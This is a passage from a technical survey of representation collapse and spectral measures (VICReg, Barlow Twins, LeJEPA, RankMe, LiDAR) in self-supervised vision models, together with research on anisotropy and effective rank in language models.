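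To isolate the effect, they trained eight models with the same transformer layers, 4,096 dimensions wide, and restricted the output layer to ranks from 32 to 4,096. The full-rank model reached the rank-32 model's final loss about 16 times faster. A low-rank output layer limits both what a model can express and what it can learn, so to separate the two, they also trained a model on an artificial language in which each sequence repeats one symbol. A transformer can represent this language almost perfectly, yet with 131,072 symbols training failed at every learning rate they tried. Each symbol also appeared only about 300 times, compared with 40,000 for the smallest vocabulary, so the bottleneck may not be the only cause. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) accepts that both limits exist and adds a second route for predictions and gradients to ease them.

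Neither limit is a reason to reward an evenly spread spectrum. The bottleneck described by Yang and colleagues constrains the ordinary rank of last-layer hidden states over many contexts. A direction with tiny variance adds as much to that rank as any other, and large output weights can amplify it, so a model could meet the requirement with a stable rank close to 1. The gradient bottleneck depends on the width and the weights of the output layer, so spreading the hidden states more evenly would not widen it.

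## Self-supervised training experiments that prevent collapse

Since 2021, several groups have changed the loss or architecture of joint-embedding methods to stop collapse, then measured how widely the representations spread and how accurately a linear probe classifies images from them. Because these researchers set the spread themselves, their results are better evidence of causation than comparisons between finished models. However, each change also affects other parts of training, and the researchers often measured spread in a different layer from the one the probe used.

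### Standardizing and decorrelating features

Hua, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Decorrelation in Self-Supervised Learning*, removed nearly everything that normally prevents collapse. They trained a ResNet-18 encoder and a projector on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, to minimize the squared distance between the outputs for two views of an image. They used no negative pairs, predictor or stop-gradient.

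They compared this bare network with two modified versions. One ended in batch normalization, which gives each output coordinate zero mean and unit variance across the batch. The other ended in a whitening layer, which multiplies the mean-subtracted outputs by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ to make their covariance matrix the identity.

| End of the projector | Standard deviation per coordinate | Mean absolute correlation | Training loss | Probe accuracy |
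|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 35.44% |
| Batch normalization | 1.00 | 0.99 | 7.01 | 70.85% |
| Whitening | 1.00 | 0.00 | 39.04 | 84.41% |

Without batch normalization or whitening, the network collapsed completely. Batch normalization prevented complete collapse, but the 128 output coordinates became nearly identical. If every pairwise correlation were 0.99, their effective rank would be 1.1. Whitening removed the correlations and raised accuracy by another 14 points. The worst representation had the lowest loss, so the loss could not be used to judge representation quality.

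Batch normalization prevented collapse only when the network could not undo the normalization. When Hua and colleagues let the layer learn its own output scale, as it normally does, the network could shrink its outputs again, and accuracy fell to 10%, the same as random guessing.

Whitening needs more samples in the batch than dimensions, so the method whitened the coordinates in groups, which left correlations between groups. Assigning coordinates to groups at random reduced these correlations, raised the estimated rank and improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 86.32% to 89.50%. More decorrelation did not always help, since accuracy rose from 85.52% to 88.75% as the groups grew from 16 to 64 coordinates, then fell to 88.29% at 128. On ImageNet, the method reached 65.18% after 200 epochs, while MoCo v2, a contrastive method with no whitening, reached 67.5%.

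### Barlow Twins and VICReg

Barlow Twins, which Zbontar and colleagues introduced in 2021, puts decorrelation into the loss. It standardizes each view's outputs across the batch and computes $C_{jk}$, the correlation between coordinate $j$ for one view and coordinate $k$ for the other. The loss is

$$L_{\text{BT}}=\sum_j(1-C_{jj})^2+\kappa\sum_{j\neq k}C_{jk}^2 ,$$

where $\kappa$ sets the balance. The first sum is small only if each coordinate varies between pictures and takes similar values for both views of one picture. The second penalizes coordinates that repeat each other. In the tests by Hua and colleagues, Barlow Twins reached 89.02% on CIFAR-10, close to their own best method.

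Bardes, Ponce and LeCun (2021), in *VICReg*, give agreement, variance and decorrelation a term each. For two batches $Z$ and $Z'$ of $n$ embeddings with $d$ coordinates, the loss they use on ImageNet is

$$\ell=25\,s(Z,Z')+25\,[v(Z)+v(Z')]+1\cdot[c(Z)+c(Z')] .$$

The agreement term, which they call invariance, is the mean squared distance between the two views:

$$s(Z,Z')=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\lVert z_i-z_i'\rVert^2 .$$

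The variance term penalizes each coordinate whose standard deviation across the batch is below 1:

$$v(Z)=\frac1d\sum_{j=1}^d\max\Big(0,\;1-\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(z^j)+0.0001}\Big),$$

where $z^j$ is coordinate $j$ across the batch. The square root is essential. The gradient of the variance itself vanishes as the values approach each other, so it could not stop a collapse already under way. The gradient of the standard deviation keeps its size until the variance is about as small as the added constant.

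The covariance term penalizes correlated coordinates:

$$c(Z)=\frac1d\sum_{j\neq k}\Sigma(Z)_{jk}^2 .$$

The formula for $s$ sums the squared differences over all coordinates, but the paper's pseudocode averages them. This makes the term 8,192 times smaller for the embeddings used on ImageNet, which matters to anyone who copies the coefficients.

Bardes and colleagues then trained a ResNet-50 for 100 epochs with different weights on the three terms:

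| Agreement | Variance | Covariance | Probe accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 1 | 68.6% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 57.5% |
| 25 | 0 | 1 | collapse |
| 0 | 25 | 1 | collapse |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | collapse |

Without the variance term, the embeddings shrink to a single vector. The covariance term cannot prevent this, because constant embeddings have zero covariance. Training works without the covariance term, but accuracy is 11 points lower. A variance term for each coordinate, used alone, allows all coordinates to be copies of one feature, as happened with batch normalization in the experiment by Hua and colleagues.

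The benefit depends on whether a method was already collapsing. SimSiam without batch normalization reached 35.1%, and the variance term raised this to 67.3%. BYOL, which was already stable, gained 0.9 points from the variance term and only 0.2 from the variance and covariance terms together. Bardes and colleagues found that the features of BYOL and SimSiam are weakly correlated even without a covariance term, which leaves little for that term to improve. After 1,000 epochs, VICReg and Barlow Twins both reached 73.2%, and BYOL reached 74.3% with no explicit term for spread.

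### The layer under pressure and the layer in use

All these methods apply their loss to the output of a projector and then discard the projector. Balestriero and colleagues report that the layer before it works better for later tasks. (VICReg calls its projector an expander, because it widens the encoder's 2,048 dimensions to 8,192.)

In Hua and colleagues' experiments, the encoder's features kept some class information even when the projector's output collapsed. Without batch normalization, the projector gave every picture the same output, from which no classifier could exceed 10% accuracy on ten equally common classes. A probe on the encoder's features still reached 35.44%. With batch normalization, the projector's output was almost one-dimensional, and the probe reached 70.85%.

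Jing and colleagues compared the spectra and found that their SimCLR model lost dimensions only after its two-layer projector, while the 2,048-dimensional representation before it kept its spread. When they trained without a projector, the loss acted directly on the representation. The representation then collapsed, and probe accuracy on ImageNet fell from 66.5% to 51.5%.

The paper also compares different linear projectors. A trainable one reached 61.1% accuracy, while one restricted to rotations reached 52.2%, hardly better than using no projector. The best, at 62.7%, was a fixed projector that keeps some coordinates and drops the rest. This is DirectCLR, which computes the loss on only the first few coordinates of the representation.

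The other coordinates still carry information because the skip connection in the encoder's last block copies features from the previous layer into all coordinates. The gradient through the block's nonlinear part also affects every channel of that previous layer. The whole representation therefore keeps a wide spectrum, even though DirectCLR applies the loss to only a small part of it. Jing and colleagues concede that the last block acts as a nonlinear projector here.

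A language model has no projector to discard after training, so a reward based on last-layer hidden states acts directly on the layer that determines the text. Probing an earlier layer is more like probing an image encoder, because later layers separate it from the reward. By analogy, the earlier layer might change less, but none of these experiments tested a transformer under reinforcement learning.

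### LeJEPA and tests against a Gaussian

VICReg controls only variances and covariances, which very different distributions can share. For example, points arranged in an X shape can have the identity as their covariance matrix. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) instead trains embeddings to follow an isotropic Gaussian, so that they form a bell curve with unit variance in every direction. Comparing whole distributions takes a lot of computation in high dimensions, so its regularizer, SIGReg, tests whether one-dimensional projections of the embeddings are Gaussian.

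At each training step SIGReg draws random unit vectors $a$ (1,024 is the recommended number) and projects the $N$ embeddings of the batch onto each of them, which gives numbers $x_i=a^\top z_i$. It then computes their empirical characteristic function,

$$\hat\varphi_a(t)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N e^{\mathrm{i}tx_i},$$

which for a large sample from a standard Gaussian is close to $e^{-t^2/2}$. The Epps–Pulley statistic measures the difference:

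$$T(a)=N\int\big|\hat\varphi_a(t)-e^{-t^2/2}\big|^2e^{-t^2/2}\,dt .$$

In practice, 17 values of $t$ between −5 and 5 are enough to approximate the integral. SIGReg is the average of $T(a)$ over the random directions. By a theorem of Cramér and Wold, the embeddings are isotropic Gaussian if their projections onto all directions are standard Gaussian. The full loss gives SIGReg a default weight of 0.05 and the agreement between views a weight of 0.95.

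VICReg is a special case of SIGReg. If $T(a)$ only checks that the projections have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then with enough directions SIGReg requires an identity covariance matrix, as VICReg does.

LeJEPA does not need the usual safeguards against complete collapse, such as a stop-gradient, predictor or teacher network. A large vision transformer trained with it reached 79% accuracy on ImageNet, and about 50 smaller networks of eight types all reached 91.5–95% on a ten-class subset. LeJEPA's regularizer, SIGReg, can therefore replace those safeguards.

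The argument that an isotropic Gaussian is the best target is less convincing. Balestriero and LeCun prove that for any unequal spectrum, a regularized linear probe has a larger bias on some task than it would with equal eigenvalues. But the bias is smaller on tasks whose answer lies along a high-variance direction. They also prove that equal eigenvalues minimize the total variance of an unregularized probe's weights, which is proportional to $\sum_i1/\lambda_i$. This sum is 2 for eigenvalues of 1 and 1, and 10.5 for 1.9 and 0.1. However, the variance of the probe's predictions on inputs from the same distribution does not depend on the spectrum, because each weight's variance, proportional to $1/\lambda_i$, is multiplied by a feature variance of $\lambda_i$. Isotropy is a sensible hedge when the task is unknown, but it need not be best for any particular task.

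### Where SIGReg misses its target

Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, tested whether SIGReg detects dimensional collapse. They confined batches of 256 embeddings to a subspace of a 64-dimensional space and used gradient descent to adjust the embeddings within it to minimize SIGReg. A test at the 5% level accepted every batch that used only 48 dimensions and 90% of those that used 32. The 48-dimensional batches scored better than real samples from an isotropic Gaussian. Using more random directions did not help, but increasing the batch size to 1,024 was enough to detect collapse to 48 dimensions.

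This is because a random direction mixes collapsed and uncollapsed dimensions. If 32 of 64 dimensions carry all the variance, the variance along a random direction still averages 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.17 across directions. Sampling error alone is about 0.09 when a variance is estimated from 256 samples. Under Das and Chaudhari's formulas and the weighting above, complete collapse raises the expected statistic about a hundredfold at this batch size, while losing half the dimensions only doubles it (before any adjustment by gradient descent).

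The same weakness appears in training. Das and Chaudhari measured the participation ratio of a LeJEPA encoder's 64-dimensional embeddings on 10,000 images from Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small pictures in 200 classes. It was 22.6 at epoch 40 and 40.0 at epoch 200. An isotropic Gaussian would score almost 64 with that many samples, so sampling error does not explain why the encoder's scores are lower.

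The agreement term also works against isotropy. If all views of picture $i$ have embeddings of length $\rho_i$, the term is proportional to $\sum_i\rho_i^2D_i$, where $D_i$ measures how much their directions differ. If a clear picture has $D=0.1$, an ambiguous one has $D=0.4$, and one must have embeddings of length 9 and the other of length 7, the sum is 27.7 when the clear picture has the longer embeddings and 37.3 when the ambiguous one does. Training therefore makes ambiguous pictures' embeddings shorter, whereas in an isotropic Gaussian length is independent of direction.

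To test whether this dependence between length and direction is harmful, Das and Chaudhari trained vision transformers on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. SIGReg reached 78.92% accuracy. A regularizer that enforced the spread more effectively, by requiring a Gaussian distribution of lengths, a uniform distribution of directions and independence between the two, reached 79.98%. Dropping the independence requirement, which is part of the Gaussian target, raised accuracy to 81.00%, although length and direction were then more dependent than under SIGReg.

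The refined version, PolarReg, reached 75.5% accuracy on the full ImageNet after 100 epochs, compared with 72.1% for LeJEPA with a network of the same size. After 400 epochs, PolarReg reached 76.7%, below the 79.8% of iBOT, an older method that relies on heuristics to avoid collapse. The lengths of the embeddings were also informative, as the probe was 91.8% accurate on the tenth of pictures with the longest embeddings.

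Other successors differ in their targets. Das and Chaudhari list VISReg, which keeps the random projections but measures the distance between distributions differently; SPHERE-JEPA, which spreads embeddings evenly over a sphere; and UR-JEPA, which deliberately concentrates them near a low-dimensional set. *Radial-VCReg* (2026) extends VICReg with radial Gaussianization, which concerns the embeddings' distances from the origin. A low-dimensional target like UR-JEPA's would make no sense if maximal spread were always best.

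### Noise satisfies a spread term

None of the terms for spread requires the embeddings to contain information about the pictures. Suppose that the embeddings of both views are independent random numbers with unit variance. In a large enough batch every coordinate varies as much as it should, and no two coordinates are correlated. The weighted VICReg terms for this case and three others, with 8,192 coordinates and the agreement term averaged as in the pseudocode, are:

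| Embeddings | Variance terms | Covariance terms | Agreement term |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same vector for every picture | 49.5 | 0 | 0 |
| One feature, shared by both views, in every coordinate | 0 | 16,382 | 0 |
| Independent noise for each view | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 8,192 uncorrelated features, shared by both views | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without the agreement term, noise scores as well as the ideal representation. Adding the term gives noise about the same loss as complete collapse. *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2023) notes that the agreement term is the only one in VICReg that compares the two views. The same argument applies to SIGReg, because Gaussian noise matches its target. It does not apply to the Barlow Twins loss as a whole, because independent noise has $C_{jj}=0$, which the first sum penalizes.

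An ordinary encoder can compute features that depend on the exact pixels and change arbitrarily with every crop, even though it cannot produce random numbers. These features can satisfy the variance and covariance terms as well as features that identify a dog do.

The VICReg run with no agreement term supports this argument. Its variance term had full weight, yet Bardes and colleagues report that the network cannot learn a good representation without agreement. The paper's table marks the run as a collapse but gives no spectrum for it. The embeddings may well have stayed spread out and failed only because nothing tied their spread to the content of the images.

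A method with real randomness makes the point more sharply. Jeong, Kim and Hero (2025), in *Probabilistic Variational Contrastive Learning*, train an encoder to output a mean $\mu_j$ and a variance $\sigma_j^2$ for each coordinate, and draw the embedding at random from that distribution. To counter dimensional collapse they add the penalty

$$\frac12\sum_j\big(\sigma_j^2+\mu_j^2-1-\ln\sigma_j^2\big).$$

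It is zero only if $\mu_j=0$ and $\sigma_j=1$ for every coordinate of every input, so the embedding is pure noise. Only the contrastive part of the loss makes the embeddings depend on the pictures.

Agreement is not sufficient either, because if the two views were identical, any fixed function of the pixels, even a meaningless one, would produce perfect agreement. The agreement term is useful because augmentation changes details such as position and colour but usually preserves the subject of the picture. In LeJEPA, with one full-sized view per picture, raising the total number of views from 4 to 10 improved accuracy on ImageNet from 53.06% to 68.97%. With more views, the representation has to agree across more versions of each picture, but each picture also takes more computation.

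*Variance-Covariance Regularization Improves Representation Learning* (2023) applies the variance and covariance terms to supervised training without the agreement term. Labels can replace that term because the classification loss already requires the representation to reflect the input.

Geometric rewards such as the stable rank and effective rank of a response matrix resemble the variance and covariance terms. They measure spread and include no comparison with a second version of the prompt, so any tie to the input has to come from another part of the training.

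A correctness reward is the closest equivalent and works somewhat like labels. But it constrains only the answer, so a model could answer correctly while its hidden states also varied in directions unrelated to the problem. The reward also gives no signal in a GRPO group whose responses are all right or all wrong.

The penalty for drifting from a reference model limits changes in the token probabilities, but allows changes in the hidden states that barely affect those probabilities. Taking the hidden states from a frozen model prevents training from filling them with noise directly, though the trained model can still learn to write text that scores highly.

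A true counterpart to the agreement term would compare hidden states for two phrasings of each problem and reward variation between problems only when it appears in both phrasings. This requires a dataset matrix, because a single response provides only one view. LLM-JEPA trains language models with paired views of the same content, but uses them in a loss term rather than a reward.

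## Correlations between rank and accuracy in pretrained vision models

Several groups have tested whether the spectrum of an encoder's representations predicts the accuracy of a linear probe, because measuring the spectrum takes only one pass over unlabelled images, while fitting a probe requires labels and more computing time. Most of the evidence comes from comparing trained encoders without changing their spectra directly.

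### Runs of one training method

Garrido and colleagues trained 110 ResNet-50 encoders with five joint-embedding methods, including VICReg and SimCLR. They computed RankMe on the projector's output and compared it with the accuracy of probes on the encoder's representation, for ImageNet and ten other datasets. Within each method, accuracy mostly rose with RankMe. Choosing hyperparameters by the highest RankMe instead of by labelled validation data lowered ImageNet accuracy by less than half a point on average.

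Some encoders did badly despite having full-rank embeddings, and on a dataset of car models the best VICReg encoder did not have the highest rank. Garrido and colleagues conclude that high rank is necessary for good performance but not sufficient, and they advise against comparing different methods by rank. They also varied settings that directly affect rank, such as the loss weights, so part of the correlation may come from separating collapsed encoders from healthy ones, which is easier than ranking the healthy ones.

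Their theoretical argument is weaker than their data. They show that the best training accuracy a linear classifier can reach grows with the ordinary rank of its input, up to the number of classes. They then extend this result to effective rank because it is a smooth version of rank. But effective rank can change without changing the best accuracy a linear classifier can reach. For example, if a representation has two features with variances 100 and 1, multiplying the second feature by 10 raises its RankMe from 1.36 to 2, yet an unregularized probe can undo the change by dividing one weight by 10.

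Scale can still matter to a regularized probe with few labels. In *Exploring the Gap Between Collapsed & Whitened Features in Self-Supervised Learning*, He and Ozay (2022) changed the spectrum of encoders after pretraining so that the eigenvalues decayed at a chosen rate. This improved transfer to other tasks and reduced the number of labels needed. Because they intervened on the spectrum, the result is better evidence of causation than a correlation, but it doesn't show whether an encoder trained to have that spectrum would benefit in the same way.

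### A preferred rate of decay

Agrawal, Mondal and colleagues (2022), in *α-ReQ*, use the power-law exponent $\alpha$ and expect the best encoders to have a value near 1. For linear regression on features with a power-law spectrum, they prove that training can take longer when $\alpha$ is large, and that an upper bound on the test error is higher when $\alpha$ is small. (A higher bound does not prove a higher error.)

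They then measured $\alpha$ at several layers of nine networks pretrained on ImageNet and fitted probes for object and scene recognition. On the object dataset STL10, the correlation between $\alpha$ and accuracy had a magnitude of 0.92. However, the deepest layers had both the highest accuracy and an $\alpha$ close to 1, so depth alone could produce much of this correlation. The paper also reports a negative correlation both above and below $\alpha = 1$, although if accuracy peaked at 1, the correlation below it would be positive. A second experiment avoids the depth problem by comparing Barlow Twins runs with different hyperparameters. In those runs, $\alpha$ tracked accuracy when the training loss did not.

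A larger sample did not support the preferred value of $\alpha$. *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen, 2026) compared 260 pretrained vision models. Among those with $\alpha$ below 1, accuracy fell as $\alpha$ approached 1, with a rank correlation of −0.54 on CIFAR-100 and −0.35 on ImageNet. The estimate of $\alpha$ also depends on the part of the spectrum used for the fit.

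Agrawal and colleagues themselves explain why no spectral measure is enough to determine accuracy. Shuffling a good encoder's outputs, so that each image gets another image's vector, only reorders the rows of the dataset matrix. The spectrum stays the same, but a probe can no longer find the classes.

### Directions that carry no information

Thilak, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR*, object that rank counts every direction with variance, whether or not it says anything about the picture. As the noise example for VICReg showed, a loss that rewards spread can itself encourage such directions. Their remedy is to treat each picture as a class of its own, with its augmented views as the members. Let $z$ be the embedding of a view of picture $x$, $\mu_x$ the mean over the views of that picture, and $\mu$ the mean over all pictures. LiDAR is the effective rank, computed from eigenvalues,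 of

$$\Sigma_w^{-1/2}\,\Sigma_b\,\Sigma_w^{-1/2},$$

$$\Sigma_b=\mathbb E_x\big[(\mu_x-\mu)(\mu_x-\mu)^\top\big],\qquad
\Sigma_w=\mathbb E_x\mathbb E_{z\mid x}\big[(z-\mu_x)(z-\mu_x)^\top\big]+\delta I .$$

$\Sigma_b$ is the variation between pictures, $\Sigma_w$ is the variation between views of one picture, and $\delta$ is a small constant that makes the inverse possible.

Suppose an embedding has two informative directions, each with a variance of 4 between pictures and 1 between views, and eight noise directions, each with a variance of 5 between views. All ten directions have a total variance of 5, so ordinary effective rank is 10. The LiDAR matrix has two eigenvalues of 4 and eight of zero (ignoring $\delta$), so LiDAR is 2. Rescaling a feature does not change LiDAR, because it scales the variance between pictures and the variance between views equally.

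Thilak and colleagues compared LiDAR with RankMe on encoders trained on ImageNet. Some of the encoders were trained with I-JEPA or data2vec, which teach a network to predict the representations of hidden parts of an image. The table gives Kendall's $\tau$ between each measure and probe accuracy. This is the share of encoder pairs that the measure ranks in the same order as probe accuracy, minus the share it ranks in the opposite order.

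| Encoders | RankMe | RankMe on augmented pictures | LiDAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-JEPA, one setting varied at a time | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| I-JEPA, random settings | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| data2vec | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| SimCLR | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| VICReg, after 100 epochs | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.81 |

Part of LiDAR's advantage comes from using augmented images, which improved RankMe in every row. RankMe's correlation for VICReg fell during training, from 0.45 at epoch 20 to 0.21 at epoch 100. VICReg's loss directly rewards spread, which might explain the decline, but data2vec's correlation was just as low without such a term.

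On VICReg, LiDAR correlated well with accuracy only when computed on the encoder's representation, and Thilak and colleagues report negative correlations for high-dimensional embeddings. Finding out which layer works requires labels, which LiDAR is supposed to make unnecessary. LiDAR also counts any feature that survives augmentation, even one that is useless for the task. Its value does not change if the outputs are shuffled between images, as long as the outputs for all views of an image stay together.

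### Different architectures and sizes

Across their whole collection, Arputharaj and colleagues found only weak to moderate rank correlations between RankMe and probe accuracy, from 0.09 to 0.46 on six datasets. Within a single architecture, the correlation was significant in 23 of 24 cases. But wider models have more dimensions to fill and are often more accurate. Dividing RankMe by the width of the representation removed most of the relation, as on CIFAR-100:

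| Architecture | RankMe | RankMe divided by width |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXT | 0.82 | 0.27 |
| RegNet | 0.90 | −0.54 |
| ResNet | 0.84 | −0.42 |
| ViT | 0.60 | 0.11 |

Across the 24 cases, the divided measure had one significant positive correlation and eight negative ones. Dividing by width overcorrects, so the negative correlations don't show that rank is harmful. In the earlier power-law example with $\alpha=1$, effective rank fell from 18% of the width at 1,000 dimensions to 11% at 4,000. Still, the results suggest that RankMe largely tracks width within a family.

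The correlation also depends on the training objective. Among the 32 self-supervised models, stable rank (after subtracting the mean) correlated with accuracy on all six datasets, while RankMe did so on only two. Among the 209 supervised models, stable rank correlated significantly with accuracy on three datasets, and the correlation was negative on satellite images.

The most consistent predictor was a low intrinsic dimension, which Arputharaj and colleagues estimated from the distances between each vector and its two nearest neighbours. Representations can have both a low intrinsic dimension and a high effective rank. For example, a curve that winds through a hundred directions has an intrinsic dimension of 1 but can have an effective rank near 100.

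Yadav (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, controlled for the number of parameters instead of dividing by width. The study measured the participation ratio of the last layer in 52 ImageNet classifiers from 13 architecture families, with 1.2 to 306 million parameters. On ImageNet images, the correlation between participation ratio and accuracy was 0.50. It rose to 0.67 when Yadav predicted both quantities from the logarithm of the parameter count and correlated the residuals. On CIFAR-10 images, it rose from 0.64 to 0.75.

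So model size, measured by parameter count, does not fully account for the relation. But Yadav did not control for width, for which parameter count is a poor substitute, and models in the same family also share training recipes. The very small p-values were calculated as if all 52 models were independent, whereas Arputharaj and colleagues resampled whole groups of related models.

These studies cannot control for accuracy because it is the outcome. Testing whether rank predicts anything beyond accuracy would require models of equal accuracy and a second outcome, such as transfer to other data. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) comes closest to this test. It compares different sets of weights for the same architecture, which holds size and width fixed, and recommends the set with higher effective manifold dimensionality, a measure related to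 rank, over the one with higher ImageNet accuracy. *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (2026) finds that a measure of how sensitive an encoder is to its input predicts whether it can bind features together. Across 26 encoders, this correlation held after controlling separately for width and parameter count.

The sign of the correlation can also change with the task. In eight text encoders fine-tuned to classify sentiment, Yadav found a correlation of −0.96 between participation ratio and accuracy. The least accurate model (83.5%) had a participation ratio of 4.43, and the most accurate (95.3%) had a participation ratio of 1.27. The number of classes may be the reason. Separating 1,000 classes can use up to 999 directions, but one direction is enough to separate two, so a good sentiment classifier can discard nearly everything else.

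Other recent results are just as mixed. *Beyond Encoder Accumulation* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.89 between the effective rank of single vision encoders and the scores of the vision-language models built on them. *Manekko* (2026) finds that effective rank does not predict the performance of encoders for 3D medical scans, though it measured rank on only ten scans at a time. According to *AdaDim* (2025), the best self-supervised models balance the dimensionality of the representation against the information it shares with the embeddings, rather than maximizing either.

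### From predictor to target

Even a perfect correlation between rank and accuracy among existing encoders would not show that raising rank improves an encoder. Suppose all directions in use have equal variance, so that effective rank equals the number of directions in use, and that accuracy is 50% plus 0.3 percentage points for every useful direction. Encoders A to E come from ordinary training, and F comes from training that rewards rank.

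| Encoder | Useful directions | Useless directions | Effective rank | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 10 | 30 | 56% |
| B | 40 | 8 | 48 | 62% |
| C | 60 | 12 | 72 | 68% |
| D | 80 | 9 | 89 | 74% |
| E | 100 | 11 | 111 | 80% |
| F | 50 | 78 | 128 | 65% |

Across A to E, the correlation between rank and accuracy is 0.999, and a straight line fitted to them predicts an accuracy of 85% for F. This is 20 points too high because the number of useless directions hardly varied among the first five encoders. Nothing in their training favoured adding useless directions, so the data contained no information about the effect of favouring them. A reward for rank increases equally with useful and useless directions, and training will add whichever kind is easier to produce. The correlation over all six encoders is still 0.67, but the encoder with the highest rank is one of the less accurate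 ones.

Similarly, in the I-JEPA runs with random settings, RankMe had a $\tau$ of 0.83, or 0.90 with augmented images, but the encoder with the highest score reached only 53.4% accuracy, while the best reached 69.0%. Thilak and colleagues were choosing among just 20 hyperparameter settings. Training a model to optimize a measure searches far more possibilities and can find exceptions to the correlation that don't appear in any existing model.

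Effective dimension is also easy to raise directly. When Yadav added noise to the last hidden layer of a ResNet-18, its participation ratio rose from 9.8 to about 229, while accuracy fell by 1.5 points. The same treatment lowered the accuracy of a DenseNet-121 by 75.7 points. Yadav interprets the negative correlation across such tests as proof that geometry causes accuracy, but noise both destroys information and changes the spectrum, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects. The positive correlation across the 52 models does, however, reverse under this intervention.

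Rank and accuracy can also diverge during training without added noise. In *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, Kakati (2026) trained small LeJEPA encoders on synthetic images generated from three known factors, and measured at each checkpoint how well a linear readout could recover those factors. In nine of ten runs with the default settings, the readout suddenly got worse and never returned to its peak, while the loss kept falling and RankMe rose. RankMe rose in all 13 declining runs that Kakati examined more closely, and in 11 of them it rose even with the mean subtracted.

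Choosing the checkpoint with the highest RankMe or LiDAR, or the lowest loss, gave an $R^2$ (the share of the factors' variance that the readout explains) that was a median of 0.21 below the best checkpoint's. Taking the last checkpoint would have given the same median shortfall. The evidence comes from one image generator and a simplified version of LeJEPA. $R^2$ did not decline for a masked autoencoder trained on the same images. The decline also disappeared when Kakati made two of the factors partly correlated between the two views instead of identical. Raising the weight of SIGReg, the loss term that encourages spread, to its recommended value made the decline rarer, but it still occurred in three of ten runs.

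## Measurements of anisotropy and rank in language models

Researchers measured the geometry of language models for years before anyone rewarded it. Early studies found that the angles between vectors were surprisingly small. Later studies measured the spectrum and found that effective rank rises and falls during pretraining, then changes in different directions depending on the kind of further training. Almost all of these studies observed models that others had trained for other purposes, so they provide more evidence about how rank changes than about its effects.

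### A narrow cone and a few large coordinates

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, computed the mean cosine similarity between the hidden states of randomly chosen words in ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. The mean was clearly positive in every layer above the input in all three models, and about 0.99 in GPT-2's last layer.

A high mean cosine similarity between word vectors does not necessarily mean that they have lost dimensions, because it mostly reflects their common mean. The differences between words could still be spread over every available dimension.

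In the same year, Gao, He and colleagues found a similar cone among the vectors that the output layer assigns to tokens, in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*. These vectors are weights, not hidden states. The explanation follows from the gradient. Let $w_v$ be the vector of token $v$, $h_n$ the hidden state in context $n$, $y_n$ the correct next token and $p_n(v)$ the probability the model gives to $v$. Gradient descent moves $w_v$ in the direction

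$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_v}=\sum_{n:\,y_n=v}h_n-\sum_n p_n(v)\,h_n .$$

The first sum moves $w_v$ towards the contexts in which $v$ is correct, and the second moves it away from all contexts. For a rare token, the first sum has very few terms. If the hidden states have a large common mean, all rare tokens drift in roughly the same direction, opposite to that mean. The argument does not explain why the hidden states have a common mean, so it explains the cone of token vectors better than it explains Ethayarajh's result. It also led Gao and colleagues to propose one of the first regularizers for isotropy in language models.

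Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, split the cosine into the contributions of single coordinates:

$$\cos(h,h')=\sum_j\frac{h_jh'_j}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert h'\rVert}.$$

Timkey and van Schijndel found that in BERT, GPT-2 and two related models, often just one to three coordinates dominated the cosine similarity between representations. For example, suppose 767 coordinates vary independently around 0 with variance 1, and one more coordinate always equals 100. The typical cosine is then $10{,}000/10{,}767\approx0.93$, and without that one coordinate it is 0. They also found that the coordinates that dominate the cosine are not the ones that most affect the model's behaviour. Standardizing each coordinate removed most of the distortion.

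Researchers have disagreed about whether anisotropy is a defect of training or simply comes with the architecture. If rare tokens caused it, models without a large vocabulary of words should escape it. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, found it in character-based language models too, and in transformers trained on speech and images. (This is a separate claim from the attention rank collapse of Dong and colleagues, which concerns the tokens of a single text.)

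Machina and Mercer (2024) replied with *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, which identifies the large Pythia models as isotropic exceptions. Ethayarajh also found anisotropy in ELMo, a recurrent network with no self-attention. Self-attention may well encourage a common direction, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for one. A common direction can coexist with any number of other directions, so this dispute does not settle how many dimensions language models use.

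### Expansion and contraction during pretraining

Li and colleagues followed the spectrum of hidden states through training. They used public checkpoints of OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, saved during training on about 4 trillion tokens, and of Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. They ran each checkpoint on 15,000 web texts of up to 512 tokens and collected the last layer's hidden state for the last token of each text. These hidden states formed the rows of a matrix, from which they computed effective rank and the power-law exponent $\alpha$.

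The training loss fell almost steadily, but effective rank went through three phases. Effective rank dropped quickly while the learning rate was still ramping up, and OLMo-2 checkpoints from this period mostly repeat the same few words. It then grew two- to threefold in what Li and colleagues call the "entropy-seeking" phase, and shrank again in the "compression-seeking" phase as variance concentrated in the leading directions. The pattern also appeared in intermediate layers, with other texts and with different sample sizes. There may be further rounds of expansion and contraction late in training, judging from the curve for OLMo-2-7B.

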